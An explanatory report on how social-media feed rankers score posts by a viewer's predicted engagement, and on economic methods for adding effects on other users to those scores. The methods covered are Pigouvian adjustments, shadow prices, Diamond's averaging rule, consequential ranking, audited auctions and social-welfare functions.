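# Counting Effects on Other Users in Recommender Ranking

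## What a feed ranker counts and what it leaves out

A feed ranker is the software that picks and orders the posts a person sees when they open a social media app. Most large services score each post based on what that person will probably do with it, such as like it, reply to it, or watch it to the end. Showing the post also affects other people. Its author gains an audience, anyone it attacks or praises may be harmed or helped, people read the replies, and some other author gets less attention. Economists have studied such effects for a century, mostly in the context of factories and farmland. This report covers attempts to include them in the ranking score.

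### How the ranking works

Facebook and X have both publicly described their rankers, which work in much the same way. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains Facebook's using an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan logs in, the system collects the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared with him since his last visit, plus some older ones he missed. There can be more than a thousand of these candidates. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500, and heavier models then predict how likely Juan is to like each one, comment on it and so on. The system combines those predictions into one score per post, sorts by score, and finally adjusts the order so that he doesn't get several videos in a row.

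X draws its candidates from accounts the viewer follows and from a search across strangers' posts. X (2026), in the documentation for its published code, lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, from liking a post to reporting it, and combines them with a formula that fits on one line. Write i for the viewer, k for the post and a for an action:

s(i,k) = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(i,k)

Here pₐ(i,k) is the predicted probability that viewer i takes action a on seeing post k, and wₐ is the weight the company puts on that action. The ranker multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results for each post, and sorts the posts by their totals.

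Companies choose the weights and change them. In 2023 Twitter, now X, gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Some weights are negative. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, gives −234 for a report, and Social Media Today gives the same figure, along with −59 for a mute and −31 for a block. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not the number of earlier viewers who took it. A claim that circulated at the time, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore wrong. Reports are rare, so the weight has to be large for such a small probability to have any effect.

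A single weight per action is a simplification. The weights in Facebook's published formula, which Social Media Today reprinted, have the same subscripts as the predictions, so they can differ from case to case. On X, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

The formula is still about the behaviour of the person whose feed is being ranked. Lada and colleagues describe the task as defining "an objective function for Juan", and the service solves that problem separately for each of more than two billion people.

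### Externality, spillover and Pigouvian adjustment

The economist Arthur Pigou set out the standard treatment of side effects in 1920. *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney, 2020) mentions his well-known case of a factory next to a laundry. If an extra hour of running the furnace earns the factory £10, but the soot costs the laundry £12 in rewashed sheets, a factory owner who looks only at his own books will run the furnace. The two businesses together will then be £2 worse off.

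The laundry's £12 loss is an externality, an effect on someone's welfare that the decision-maker's objective does not include. Pigou's remedy was a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others (or a subsidy, where the side effect is good). If the factory owner is charged £12 an hour, he gives up the hour worth £10 but still runs one worth £15. He has internalized the externality, meaning that his objective now includes the harm from the soot.

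In a feed, the decision is whether to show post k to viewer i, and the objective is the ranking score s(i,k). A spillover is any effect that what one user sees has on another user's behaviour or welfare. If my reply brings a friend back to the app, that is a spillover whether or not the friend is better off. A spillover is an externality only if it changes somebody's welfare and the score leaves it out. A Pigouvian adjustment is a penalty or bonus added to s(i,k), equal to the effect on everyone else of showing that post to that viewer once more. No money has to change hands, because the company that runs the ranker already sets the scores.

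Fleurbaey and colleagues argue that the word "externality" should apply well beyond markets, to any influence on a third party that no economic, social or psychological mechanism aligns with the social good. Their examples include online networks, which provide company for isolated people but also allow bullying.

### One post in a small network

Ruth, the head of a primary school, has cancelled a trip. Tom, a parent, writes a cruel and quite funny post about her. Nina follows both Tom and Joe, who has just posted a photo of a loaf he baked.

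Suppose the model gives Nina a 4% chance of liking Tom's post, a 6% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With X's August 2026 weights, and ignoring every other term, the post scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 − 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.30. Joe's bread post has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no real chance of a report, so it scores 0.15 and ranks below Tom's. These probabilities are invented, but the result is consistent with what researchers find on the real feed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which X's algorithm put engagement above all else in building people's feeds.

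Nina laughs, adds a joke of her own in the replies and reposts the thing to her friends.

| Who | What changes for them | Does Nina's score for the post register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nina, the viewer | Amusement, and ten minutes in the thread | Yes, as her own predicted actions |
| Tom, the creator | Attention, and a lesson in what gets attention | No; her like counts as something she does, whatever it is worth to him |
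| Ruth, the target | Humiliation, perhaps messages from strangers | No, except so far as Nina might report the post |
| People who read the replies | A funnier or nastier thread | No |
| Friends who receive the repost | A post they would otherwise have missed | Only the chance that Nina reposts, and nothing about how they take it |
| Joe, who loses the top slot | Fewer readers for his bread | No |
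| Ruth's son, who has no account | A miserable parent at dinner | No |

The report term depends on how likely the viewer is to report a post, so it doesn't measure the harm to Ruth. Suppose another viewer, Omar, is just as likely as Nina to like Tom's post or reply to it, but has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. His score for the post falls to about 0.09, below his score for the bread post. Yet Ruth is harmed about as much whether Omar or Nina sees Tom's post, and possibly more if Nina does, since Nina joins in. The penalty moves the post away from people who would object and leaves it in front of those who will enjoy it. X describes the negative weights as "pushing down content the user would likely dislike". If the ranker ever scored the post for Ruth herself, her high chance of blocking Tom would push it down, and she might never see it even if the rest of the town did.

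Filters may catch some of this before or after the scoring, but outsiders can't tell how much. Kumari reported in August 2026, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, that X keeps private the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. A mean joke about a head teacher may well not break any.

Ranking for one viewer at a time is sometimes the right approach, and *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives a simple model of when it works. In the model, the recommender knows everyone's tastes perfectly, the stock of posts is fixed, and each user's welfare depends only on how well their own recommendation suits them. Giving each person their best match then also gives the highest total welfare, and no decision affects any other. If what creators make depends on whose posts get shown, the decisions do depend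 on each other. Boutilier and colleagues doubt that any large platform optimizes over the whole system to account for this. Their starting model also leaves out Ruth, because welfare in it comes only from the post a user receives. If she were included, the decisions would depend on each other even if nobody ever wrote a new post.

### Six channels

Side effects of showing a post reach other people through feedback to creators, onward spread, harm to targets, social comparison, congestion, and information.

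Nina's reply gives feedback to Tom, the post's creator. It may please him, and it may teach him to write more posts like this one, which affects people who have never heard of Ruth. A kind comment can likewise keep a shy newcomer posting. Twitter's 2023 formula had one term that depended on the creator's response. According to an analyst's reading in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a reply that the author then answered was worth 75 retweets. That term did not estimate whether the exchange did Tom or anyone else any good. It is missing from the fifteen actions in X's documentation of May 2026.

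Onward spread covers everything that follows when Nina reposts. The formula counts the repost as her action, with the same weight whether her friends love the post or hate it. When the ranker later scores the post for one of those friends, it makes a new prediction of that friend's actions, and none of this affects its earlier decision to show Nina the post.

A post can harm its target without anyone clicking on it. Nina might read the post, think a little less of Ruth and scroll on. She takes no action for the ranker to predict, so no choice of weights can account for the harm. The target can also be a group, and then the harm falls on many people the post doesn't name.

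Social comparison depends on what people can see of each other's lives and success. When Nina likes Tom's post, its public like count goes up by one. Joe sees that count, compares it with his own, and may feel worse about his bread even though nobody has criticized it. Holiday photos can have the same effect without like counts.

Congestion arises because attention is limited. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that on X a few thousand candidates compete for 35 places in a feed. In an engineering post on its ranking system, Facebook (2021) warns that acquaintances who post all the time can crowd out posts from the people a user is closest to. Fleurbaey and colleagues quote an account of the same problem from William Forster Lloyd's 1832 lectures. When two people share a purse, each spends a guinea from it about as carefully as he would spend half a guinea of his own, because the other bears half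 the loss. With many sharers, the reason to economize vanishes. Prolific posters draw on their followers' attention in the same way.

The ranker's sorting step deals with part of this, since Nina gets whichever post scores higher for her, but it leaves out the difference to Joe. Tom gains some of what Joe loses, so the total may hardly change, or it may change a good deal if ten readers mean more to a beginner than to a man who already has thousands. After the sum, X does lower the scores of additional posts by the same author. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The stated purpose is variety for the viewer, though other creators benefit.

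Information is the least visible channel and often a helpful one. The system uses early engagements with a post in its predictions for later viewers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also lists a graph of past interactions as one source of candidate posts. So Nina's click helps determine what strangers see. This can spare them dull posts, but it can also give a lasting advantage to a post that got early clicks by chance. *Fair ranking* (2022), a review of research on fairness in rankings, calls one such effect the first-exposed advantage, where early clicks bring exposure and exposure brings more clicks. X's code can offset this slightly by lifting one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed, provided the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. The viewer may get a slightly worse feed that day, but the system gains information about the post that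 is useful for all later viewers.

### Regret is a different problem

Much criticism of feeds concerns the viewer's own welfare. People stay up too late, or stare at things they'd rather not have seen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* approved of Twitter's 2023 formula because it seemed to leave out implicit signals such as pausing over a post, which reward trash that people "can't help rubbernecking". X has since added viewing time to the formula. Its August 2026 weights give each predicted second 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

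If Nina wastes an evening this way and regrets it the next morning, the score was a poor measure of what is good for her. This failure harms the person the ranker is supposed to serve, and fixing it takes a better estimate of her interests, which doesn't require considering anyone else. Lada and colleagues explain that Facebook tries to improve its estimate by surveying people on whether a post was worth their time and using the answers when it combines the predictions.

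Surveying Nina won't help Ruth, though. Nina may sincerely say, both now and a year later, that Tom's post was worth her time. A ranker that perfectly served her considered wishes would then show her more of Tom's posts. We can tell the two problems apart by assuming that the viewer has no regrets and checking whether anyone is still worse off.

Some cases involve harm to both the user and other people. Suppose Nina, a nurse, scrolls until two in the morning before an early shift. The lost sleep is a harm to Nina herself, and a ranker that gave more weight to her well-being would have prevented it. If her patients get worse care the next day, the harm to them is an externality.

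## Adding effects on other people to a post's score

Nina's score for Tom's post leaves out the effect on Ruth. To include it, the ranker needs a number for how much worse off Ruth becomes when one more person reads the post, in the same units as Nina's enjoyment. That number is hard to get, but suppose for now that it is known. The rest is short algebra, most of which economists worked out before feeds existed.

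### Where the correction comes from

Let x be the complete list of who sees what across the service, and let Uⱼ(x) be the welfare of person j. It depends on the whole list, because what Nina sees can matter to Ruth. Total welfare is

W(x) = Σⱼ Uⱼ(x)

where the sum runs over everybody, including Ruth's son, who has no account. This version gives everyone's gains equal weight, though an objective could weight some people more than others.

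Now make one change to the list, and show post k to viewer i. Total welfare changes by

ΔW = ΔUᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ΔUⱼ

The first term is the viewer's own gain, v(i,k). The second adds up the gains and losses of everyone else, e(i,k), and this is the Pigouvian adjustment. The corrected score is their sum:

s*(i,k) = v(i,k) + e(i,k)

Suppose post A is worth 5 to the viewer and −3 to other people, while post B is worth 4 to the viewer and +0.5 to others. A ranker that counts only value to the viewer puts A first. Adding the effects on others gives corrected scores of 2 for A and 4.5 for B, so B moves ahead. The viewer loses 1 unit and other people gain 3.5. The estimate of A's harm doesn't have to be very accurate, because B stays ahead as long as the true harm is more than 0.5. If a post's corrected score is below zero, leaving the slot empty is better than showing the post.

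For Tom's post, e includes his pleasure at the attention, Ruth's distress, and the effects on people who read the replies. It should not include Joe's loss of the top slot. The e for Joe's bread post already includes his benefit from gaining a reader, so that benefit counts when the ranker compares the two posts. Subtracting it from Tom's score as well would count it twice.

The company can add e to a post's score without charging or paying anyone. LinkedIn similarly added a term for how much creators benefit from getting a response.

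The units are more awkward. X's score of about 0.30 for Tom's post is on a scale where a like that is certain to happen counts 0.5, and that scale gives no way to convert a miserable afternoon for Ruth into a number of likes. The score is also only a proxy for v, so if it overstates what Nina gets from the post, the order will be wrong even with a perfect estimate of e.

### Setting a floor instead

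A company might not want to add Nina's amusement to Ruth's distress at all. It could decide to give viewers as much value as possible, provided that the total effect on other people stays above some floor F:

maximize Σ v(i,k) x(i,k), subject to Σ e(i,k) x(i,k) ≥ F

where x(i,k) is 1 if viewer i sees post k and 0 otherwise. The standard way to solve this is to attach a price λ to the constraint and maximize

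Σ [v(i,k) + λ e(i,k)] x(i,k) − λF

The last term is the same for every possible feed, so the ranker can ignore it and sort by v + λe, which is the corrected score with a weight of λ on e. Economists call λ a shadow price. It is how much viewer value the service would gain if it lowered the floor by one unit.

An example with one slot in each of two people's feeds shows where the weight on effects on others comes from. The first slot can hold A or B from the earlier example. The second can hold post C, worth 6 to its viewer and −1 to others, or post D, worth 4 to its viewer and +1 to others. A ranker that counts only value to the viewer picks A and C, and their total effect on others is −4.

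Replacing A with B loses viewers 1 and improves things for others by 3.5, so viewers lose 0.29 per unit others gain. Replacing C with D loses viewers 2 and gains others 2, a ratio of 1. The ranker replaces A first because viewers lose less per unit gained. Any floor between −4 and −0.5 needs only that swap, and λ is 0.29. A floor of 0 also requires replacing C with D a quarter of the time, and λ rises to 1. C and D then tie at 5, so the ranker can alternate between them.

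A practical advantage of the floor is that the company can state it in whatever units it measures, such as abusive messages received per day, and raise λ until the total meets it. The company doesn't have to state beforehand how many likes would offset an abusive message, although its choice of floor implies a number. The disadvantage is that λ depends on what people are posting. In a week when posts are nastier than usual, viewers lose more to meet the same floor, and the implied value of sparing Ruth rises even though nothing about her has changed.

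A threshold can also apply to each post instead of to the total. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a recommender that removes every option whose expected welfare is below a cut-off, then ranks the rest by engagement as usual. The welfare there is the user's own, but a ranker could apply the same rule to effects on others. A cut-off of −2 would remove post A. It would also remove a post worth 50 to its viewer and −2.1 to others. A floor on the total would keep that post, because making up the 2.1 units elsewhere would reduce value to viewers by only about 0.6, or 0.29 per unit. A strict enough cut-off can leave nothing to recommend.

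For some harms, the cut-off may still be the better rule. A floor on the total lets the service offset Ruth's humiliation with many mildly pleasant bread photos, even though Ruth gets none of the benefit.

### One weight for every comment

Estimating e separately for every viewer and post may be impractical. A company may only be able to change the weight on an action, such as commenting, for all viewers and posts at once. It must then choose a single weight for comments, even though the harm from a comment varies a great deal.

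In *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), Diamond solved the equivalent problem for congested facilities such as toll roads. If every user causes the same congestion, a single surcharge equal to its cost is enough for an efficient outcome. If users cause different amounts but must all pay the same price, the best surcharge is an average of the costs they cause, weighted by how much each group's use responds to the price.

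For a ranker, let w be the correction per comment, eₕ the effect on others of a comment of type h, and rₕ the number of extra comments of that type when w rises by one unit. The ranker now maximizes viewer value plus w for each comment. At the margin it gives up w of viewer value for the last comment it gains, since otherwise it would have gone further or stopped sooner. Raising w slightly therefore changes total welfare, per unit of w, by

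Σₕ rₕ (eₕ − w)

Setting this to zero gives Diamond's rule:

w = Σₕ rₕ eₕ / Σₕ rₕ

Suppose each comment on a family post is worth +2 to other people and each comment on a political post is worth −6. A one-unit rise in the weight brings 10 more family comments and 5 more political ones. Then w = (10 × 2 − 5 × 6) / 15, or about −0.67. The ranker slightly discourages all comments, when it ought to encourage the family ones and discourage the political ones much more.

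The best single weight, −0.67, raises total welfare by only 3.3 units. Separate weights for the two types of comment, +2 and −6, would raise it by 110 units, assuming that the responses stay constant and that each type responds only to its own weight.

It's also easy to average over the wrong comments. Say 900 of the 1,000 comments on the service each day are on family posts, and averaging over existing comments gives +1.2. The comments that promotion would add are much more political, so a weight of +1.2 would leave total welfare 22.8 units lower than no correction. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of teaching notes by Struyven (2012), makes the same point about pollution: "we care more about dirty, fast cars", where the fast cars are the ones whose drivers respond most to the tax.

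The obvious remedy is to use more than one weight. X already uses one weight for replies between people who follow each other and another for all other replies, and a company could split by topic in the same way. The more the externality differs between the groups, the more a split helps. Splitting by topic won't be enough if the company also wants to favour particular people. Sheshinski (2004) showed in *On atmosphere externality and corrective taxes* that a tax system that also aims to redistribute income needs a different corrective tax for each household.

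Diamond's average also relies on demand depending only on price. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* also considers the case where demand depends on congestion too, and the best price then generally differs from that average. Comment threads look like this case, since people comment partly because others have.

### Effects that arrive later

If the ranker puts Tom's post at the top this morning, more people share it. The ranker uses share counts as an input, so the post is still near the top in the afternoon. The morning's decision also affects the afternoon's readers, so a correction based only on its immediate effects will be too small.

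*On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms* (Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) models ranking as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions in which each one affects the conditions for the next. At every step, the ranker orders a set of posts using their current features, such as likes and comments. Users react, and their reactions produce the features for the next step. The model is "Markov" because the next features depend only on the present features and order, not on anything earlier. The model assigns each step a welfare loss, for example for misinformation in the top position, and adds up the losses over the whole sequence.

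Tabibian and colleagues don't try to measure what viewers get from a feed. They take an existing ranker, assume that it serves viewers well in the short run, and look for a new one that minimizes

expected total cost + κ × (distance from the existing ranker)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It applies because the rankers choose orders at random, with better orders more likely. The parameter κ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the old ranking.

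The best new ranker reweights the old one. It multiplies the old probability of each order by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the order's expected future cost grows, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the old ranker puts Tom's post first 80% of the time and Joe's 20%, and putting Tom first leads to a future cost of 2 while putting Joe first leads to none. With κ = 1, the factor for putting Tom first is e⁻², or 0.135, and the probability of that order drops to 35%. With κ = 10, it drops only to 77%. In logarithms, the reweighting subtracts cost/κ from the old score, so this is another version of v + λe, where e includes the future and 1/κ replaces the shadow price.

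Calculating the exact answer requires generating many sequences from the old ranker and reweighting them. This works badly when the old ranker almost never produces a good sequence, so Tabibian and colleagues also trained a simpler ranker to approximate the best one.

They tested both in a 20-step simulation with four posts at a time. Half the posts had a 60% chance of being misinformation and the rest had a 10% chance. Some posts were far more viral than others, and a higher position brought more shares. The existing ranker sorted by shares. A third ranker, used for comparison, marked down risky posts by a fixed amount. When the rankers agreed about equally with the order by shares, both forward-looking rankers put less misinformation at the top than the fixed markdown did. The exact version did best, and it treated viral and non-viral risky posts differently.

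A second test used 68,016 comments from 3,173 discussions on Reddit's politics forum. The starting ranker put the newest of five comments first, and the trained ranker reduced both incivility and unreliable claims in the top position with little change to that order. The trained ranker again did better than the fixed markdown. However, the comments were historical, so changing their order couldn't change what anybody wrote next. Tabibian and colleagues suggest that this makes the test conservative, and they may be right. It also means that the test couldn't show any benefit from looking ahead at users' reactions. The evidence for that benefit comes from the simulation, where the researchers wrote the rules for how users behave.

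### Charging the people who want attention

A ranker can predict what Nina will do with a post more easily than it can predict how much an advertiser, or Tom, values her attention. Auctions are one way to find out. Theoretical work usually uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. With one slot, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and no bidder can do better than to bid what the slot is worth to them.

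*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version, in which each bidder pays for the externality it imposes on everyone else in the auction, a group that doesn't include Ruth. The paper also uses "externality" for the effect neighbouring items have on each other's clicks, as when a friend's hiking post draws attention to an advert for boots below it. Neither meaning covers harm to people outside the feed.

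*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty to account for effects on other people. An advertiser values a slot at v, and its advert has an effect e on others, which the advertiser ignores. After the auction, the auctioneer audits the winners and charges each a penalty of −e, so an advertiser whose advert benefits others receives a payment. An advertiser who expects this will bid v + e, so the advert with the highest bid is also the one that does the most good in total. If posts A and B were adverts, A's owner would bid 2 and B's would bid 4.5. The auctioneer needn't audit every winner, because a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold penalty gives the same expected penalty.

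Parker and colleagues also study a penalty on everyone who enters the auction, whether or not they win. The penalty doesn't change how much advertisers bid once they enter, so it is only useful for keeping some of them out. With plenty of slots, it is right to keep out anyone whose v + e is below zero. With few slots, it can also be right to keep out advertisers who would add to total welfare. For example, advert A would add 2 to total welfare, but if it entered, it would outbid B by 5 to 4, and B would have added 4.5.

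Inaccurate audits can make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, a small advertiser values a slot at 1 and does 1 unit of good to others, while a large one values it at 2 and does 3 units of harm. The auctioneer audits a tenth of winners, and an audit leads to a penalty 40% of the time for the good advertiser and 50% of the time for the harmful one. A penalty above 25 drives out the good advertiser, but driving out the harmful one takes a penalty above 40 because it has more to gain from the slot. A penalty between 25 and 40 therefore leaves only the harmful advertiser.

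To estimate possible gains, Parker and colleagues simulated auctions with 11,853 posts from X that had Community Notes, which are labels that users write on possibly misleading posts and other users rate. They used engagement to estimate the value to an advertiser, and the notes and their ratings to estimate the effect on others. At their baseline estimate of the harm, penalizing winners raised welfare by $52 a month per winning advert, while penalizing everyone who entered raised it by $20. Scaled up to the political adverts on Facebook in 2018, the gains were roughly $1–10 million a month.

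The researchers call that figure illustrative, and it seems to be no more than that. Many of the posts probably weren't adverts. To simulate the penalty on winners, the researchers awarded slots by v + e, as if every audit were accurate and every advertiser had responded perfectly. The penalty therefore had to do at least as well as the ordinary auction, and the size of its advantage depends on how much harm they assumed.

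*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary posts. Every user has a budget of credits and says how much they value having a given post seen. Software bids on their behalf for places in their followers' feeds. To set each bid, it divides the stated value by the shadow price of a credit, which is how much a credit saved today would be worth later. The winning bidders pay the highest losing bid.

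The system also taxes users' credits based on a quality score for each post, which covers things like toxicity and misinformation. At the highest rate, a user with no more than the standard budget loses 49% of their credits for a post of quality 0.3 and 9% for one of quality 0.7. It shares the proceeds among users in proportion to the quality of their posts, up to a cap. The tax isn't quite Pigouvian, because it depends on the user's budget and not directly on how many people saw the post.

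Lee and Sundaram simulated three artificial networks of 100 users, half of whom habitually produced low-quality posts, and a network of 1,005 people built from real email records. The auction raised producer welfare by an average of 31.4% in the artificial networks and 36.3% in the email network, compared with feeds that sorted by viewer interest, quality or consumer welfare. Producer welfare is the value that posters put on being seen, which the other feeds had no data on.

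The tax, which deals with harm to others, had a smaller effect. In the artificial networks, even the highest rate raised the average quality of what people saw only modestly. Good posters soon reached the cap on their credits, and the surplus went back to the poor ones. Simply sorting by quality did better on this measure in every network. Groups of users could also gain at others' expense by misstating their values together, and the tax reduced but did not eliminate those gains.

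More encouragingly, the auction spread views more evenly in the email network than sorting the feed by viewer interest did. The Gini coefficient for views (0 if everyone gets the same number, near 1 if one person gets them all) was 0.53 with the auction and 0.58 with sorting. A version of the bidding software that looked only one round ahead lowered it to 0.35 but produced less value for posters.

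The usual reason to charge people, rather than just lower their posts' scores, is that they may start to post something better. Lee and Sundaram's simulated users never change what they post and never repost anything, so the simulation doesn't test whether charging would improve posts. Both proposals charge the person seeking attention, unlike a tax on the platform. For ordinary posts, a company that trusts its quality scores could use those scores directly in the ranking and skip the credits.

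### When small improvements lead nowhere

The corrected score measures the effect of one change while everything else stays the same. If each additional showing of a post does less good than the one before, a ranker can reach the best possible set of feeds by repeatedly making changes that raise total welfare. This approach can fail when people's choices reinforce one another.

Suppose Nina and Omar can each see either gossip or a gardening thread. Gossip is worth 3 to whoever reads it. The gardening thread is worth 1 to someone alone in it, and 5 to each of them if both are there to talk.

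| What the ranker shows | Nina's welfare | Omar's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip to both | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gardening to Nina, gossip to Omar | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gossip to Nina, gardening to Omar | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gardening to both | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If both are reading gossip, the gardening thread's corrected score for Nina is 1, because she gets 1 from it and Omar, who isn't there, gets nothing. Gossip scores 3, so the ranker keeps showing it to her. The same is true for Omar. The ranker has counted every effect on other people correctly, but the total remains 6 when 10 is available.

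If Omar were already in the thread, its score for Nina would be 9, which is 5 for her plus the 4 that Omar gains from her company. So the correct adjustment for the same viewer and post is 0 when Omar is absent and 4 when he is there. An estimate of e taken from today's feeds may be accurate for the next small change but badly wrong for a large one.

Boutilier and colleagues find a similar difficulty with creators. They imagine a recommender that can tell every creator what to make. The gain from moving one creator to a new subject depends on what the others are making, so the recommender has to choose all the creators' subjects together.

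In the gardening example, the ranker would have to move Nina and Omar at the same time, or let the total get worse for a while. Consequential ranking could in principle find such a route, because it optimizes a total over a whole sequence of feeds. But it also penalizes large departures from the old ranker. The ranker that Tabibian and colleagues trained also improves by small steps, so it could get stuck on gossip too.

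## Whose gains count, and how much

Suppose a change to the ranker raises the share of posts that Ann likes from 0.40 to 0.50 and cuts Ben's from 0.05 to 0.01. The sum of the two rates rises from 0.45 to 0.51, so a company that judges the change by this sum will keep it. If the company instead added the natural logarithms of the rates, which respond to proportional changes, the total would fall from −3.91 to −5.30, because Ann's rate rose by a quarter while Ben's fell by four-fifths.

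A person's welfare weight is how much a one-unit gain to them adds to the objective. A company that adds up likes values Ann's and Ben's equally, even if nobody there has thought about it. If Ann's weight is 1, the change stops being worthwhile once Ben's weight exceeds 2.5 (0.10 divided by 0.04).

Weighting all likes equally can give some people much more weight than others. If Ann likes anything pleasant and Ben likes only things he loves, the total counts her mild approval as much as his delight. If she also scrolls through 500 posts a day and he sees 20, the change adds 50 likes a day from her and loses less than one from him. The weights on different actions also favor some people over others. X's August 2026 formula gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, so people who respond to a good post by arguing about it count for more in the total than people who just like it.

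### When the weights change the ranking

None of this affects the order of anyone's feed if the feeds are truly separate. Write μᵢ for person i's welfare weight and xᵢ for their feed. If i's welfare depends only on xᵢ, the company maximizes

Σᵢ μᵢ Uᵢ(xᵢ)

and each term involves a different feed. The best feed for Ann is the same whether her weight is 1 or 7, as long as it is positive. This is the case that Boutilier and colleagues call "fully local".

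Spillovers end this independence. With weights, the corrected score for showing post k to viewer i becomes

s*(i,k) = μᵢ v(i,k) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ μⱼ ΔUⱼ

If Nina gains 3 from Tom's post, Ruth loses 2, and nobody else is affected, the score is positive only if Ruth's weight is less than 1.5 times Nina's.

Scarcity links people too. Zhang, Zhang and Friedman (2017), in *Pareto Efficient Recommendation*, looked at online shops and services with limited stock, where giving an item to one customer can mean that another goes without. They look for allocations in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which economists call Pareto efficient. There are usually many of these, and some are extremely lopsided. To pick one, the method works out the largest benefit each customer could possibly get and then minimizes

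Σᵢ wᵢ (shortfall of customer i from that best case)²

Zhang and colleagues set every wᵢ to 1 to treat customers equally. But the formula squares the shortfalls, so it still weights customers' gains unequally. A small gain to someone 10 units short of their best counts ten times as much as the same gain to someone 1 unit short.

The third case is a decision that applies to everybody, such as whether to launch a new feature. Companies usually make these decisions with A/B tests, which give the feature to a random group of users and compare that group's average with everyone else's. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website with ten users who each visit once a day. A feature that doubles total visits might double everyone's, or it might more than quadruple some people's and reduce the rest. The usual report shows the same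 average for both. The researchers, who worked at LinkedIn, applied a measure of inequality to thousands of the company's experiments and found that changes with no effect on the average often weren't neutral for everyone.

### Five ways of adding people up

A social-welfare function turns a list of people's welfare levels into one number to maximize. The table lists five common ones. The last column shows how much a small gain to person i adds to that number, which is the welfare weight the function implies.

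| Function | Formula | Weight on a small gain to person i |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Σ uᵢ | 1 |
| Concave sum, here with square roots | Σ √uᵢ | 1 / (2√uᵢ) |
| Nash product, in logarithms | Σ log uᵢ | 1 / uᵢ |
| Maximin | the smallest uᵢ | 1 for the worst-off person, 0 for the rest |
| Generalized Gini | Σ wᵣ u₍ᵣ₎ | wᵣ, where r is the person's rank from the bottom |

Philosophers call concave sums prioritarian because these sums give priority to people who have less. In the generalized Gini function, u₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off person, u₍₂₎ is that of the next worst-off, and so on. The weights never increase from the worst-off person to the best-off.

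The example below gives invented welfare levels for Ann, Ben and a third user, Cara, under four settings of a ranker. The example uses generalized Gini weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

| Setting | Ann | Ben | Cara | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum | Generalized Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 8.00 | 100 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 8.41 | 288 | 2 | 13.3 |
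| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 | 8.00 | 324 | 4 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 6.71 | 125 | 5 | 10.0 |

Each setting is the best one under at least one function. Setting 1 has the highest sum, Setting 2 has the highest sum of square roots and the highest generalized Gini value, Setting 3 has the highest product, and Setting 4 has the highest minimum.

The functions differ in how strongly they favour Cara. In Setting 1, a small gain to her counts the same as one to Ann in the sum, 3 times as much in the generalized Gini function, 5 times as much with square roots and 25 times as much in the Nash product. If Ann's welfare rose to 2,500, the Nash product's ratio would also rise to 2,500, but the generalized Gini ratio would stay at 3 because it depends only on which user has the higher welfare.

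The Nash product suits a company unsure how to compare people, because the units chosen for each person's welfare don't affect which setting wins. If the company measured Ann's welfare in units half the size, every product in the table would double and Setting 3 would still win. But the winner can depend on where zero is. If the company added 10 to everybody's welfare, Setting 2 would win with 26 × 19 × 12 = 5,928. Neither logarithms nor square roots work for negative welfare, which Ruth may have after Tom's post, so the company would have to choose a lower baseline, and that choice affects the result.

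Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest a way to find out how much inequality a decision-maker will put up with. They use the Atkinson index, which for any positive ε other than 1 is

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x)

Here xᵢ is a quantity such as person i's number of visits, and a larger ε means a stronger dislike of inequality. The index A is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and an outcome with total T is worth T × (1 − A).

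To find ε, they ask people to imagine running a company that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from half its users. Engineers can change the split from 95/5 to 70/30, but the company will lose some visits. People are asked for the lowest weekly total they would accept in return for the more even split. By the formula, an answer of 900,000 gives an ε of about 0.22, and an answer of about 476,000 gives an ε of 1, which corresponds to the Nash product.

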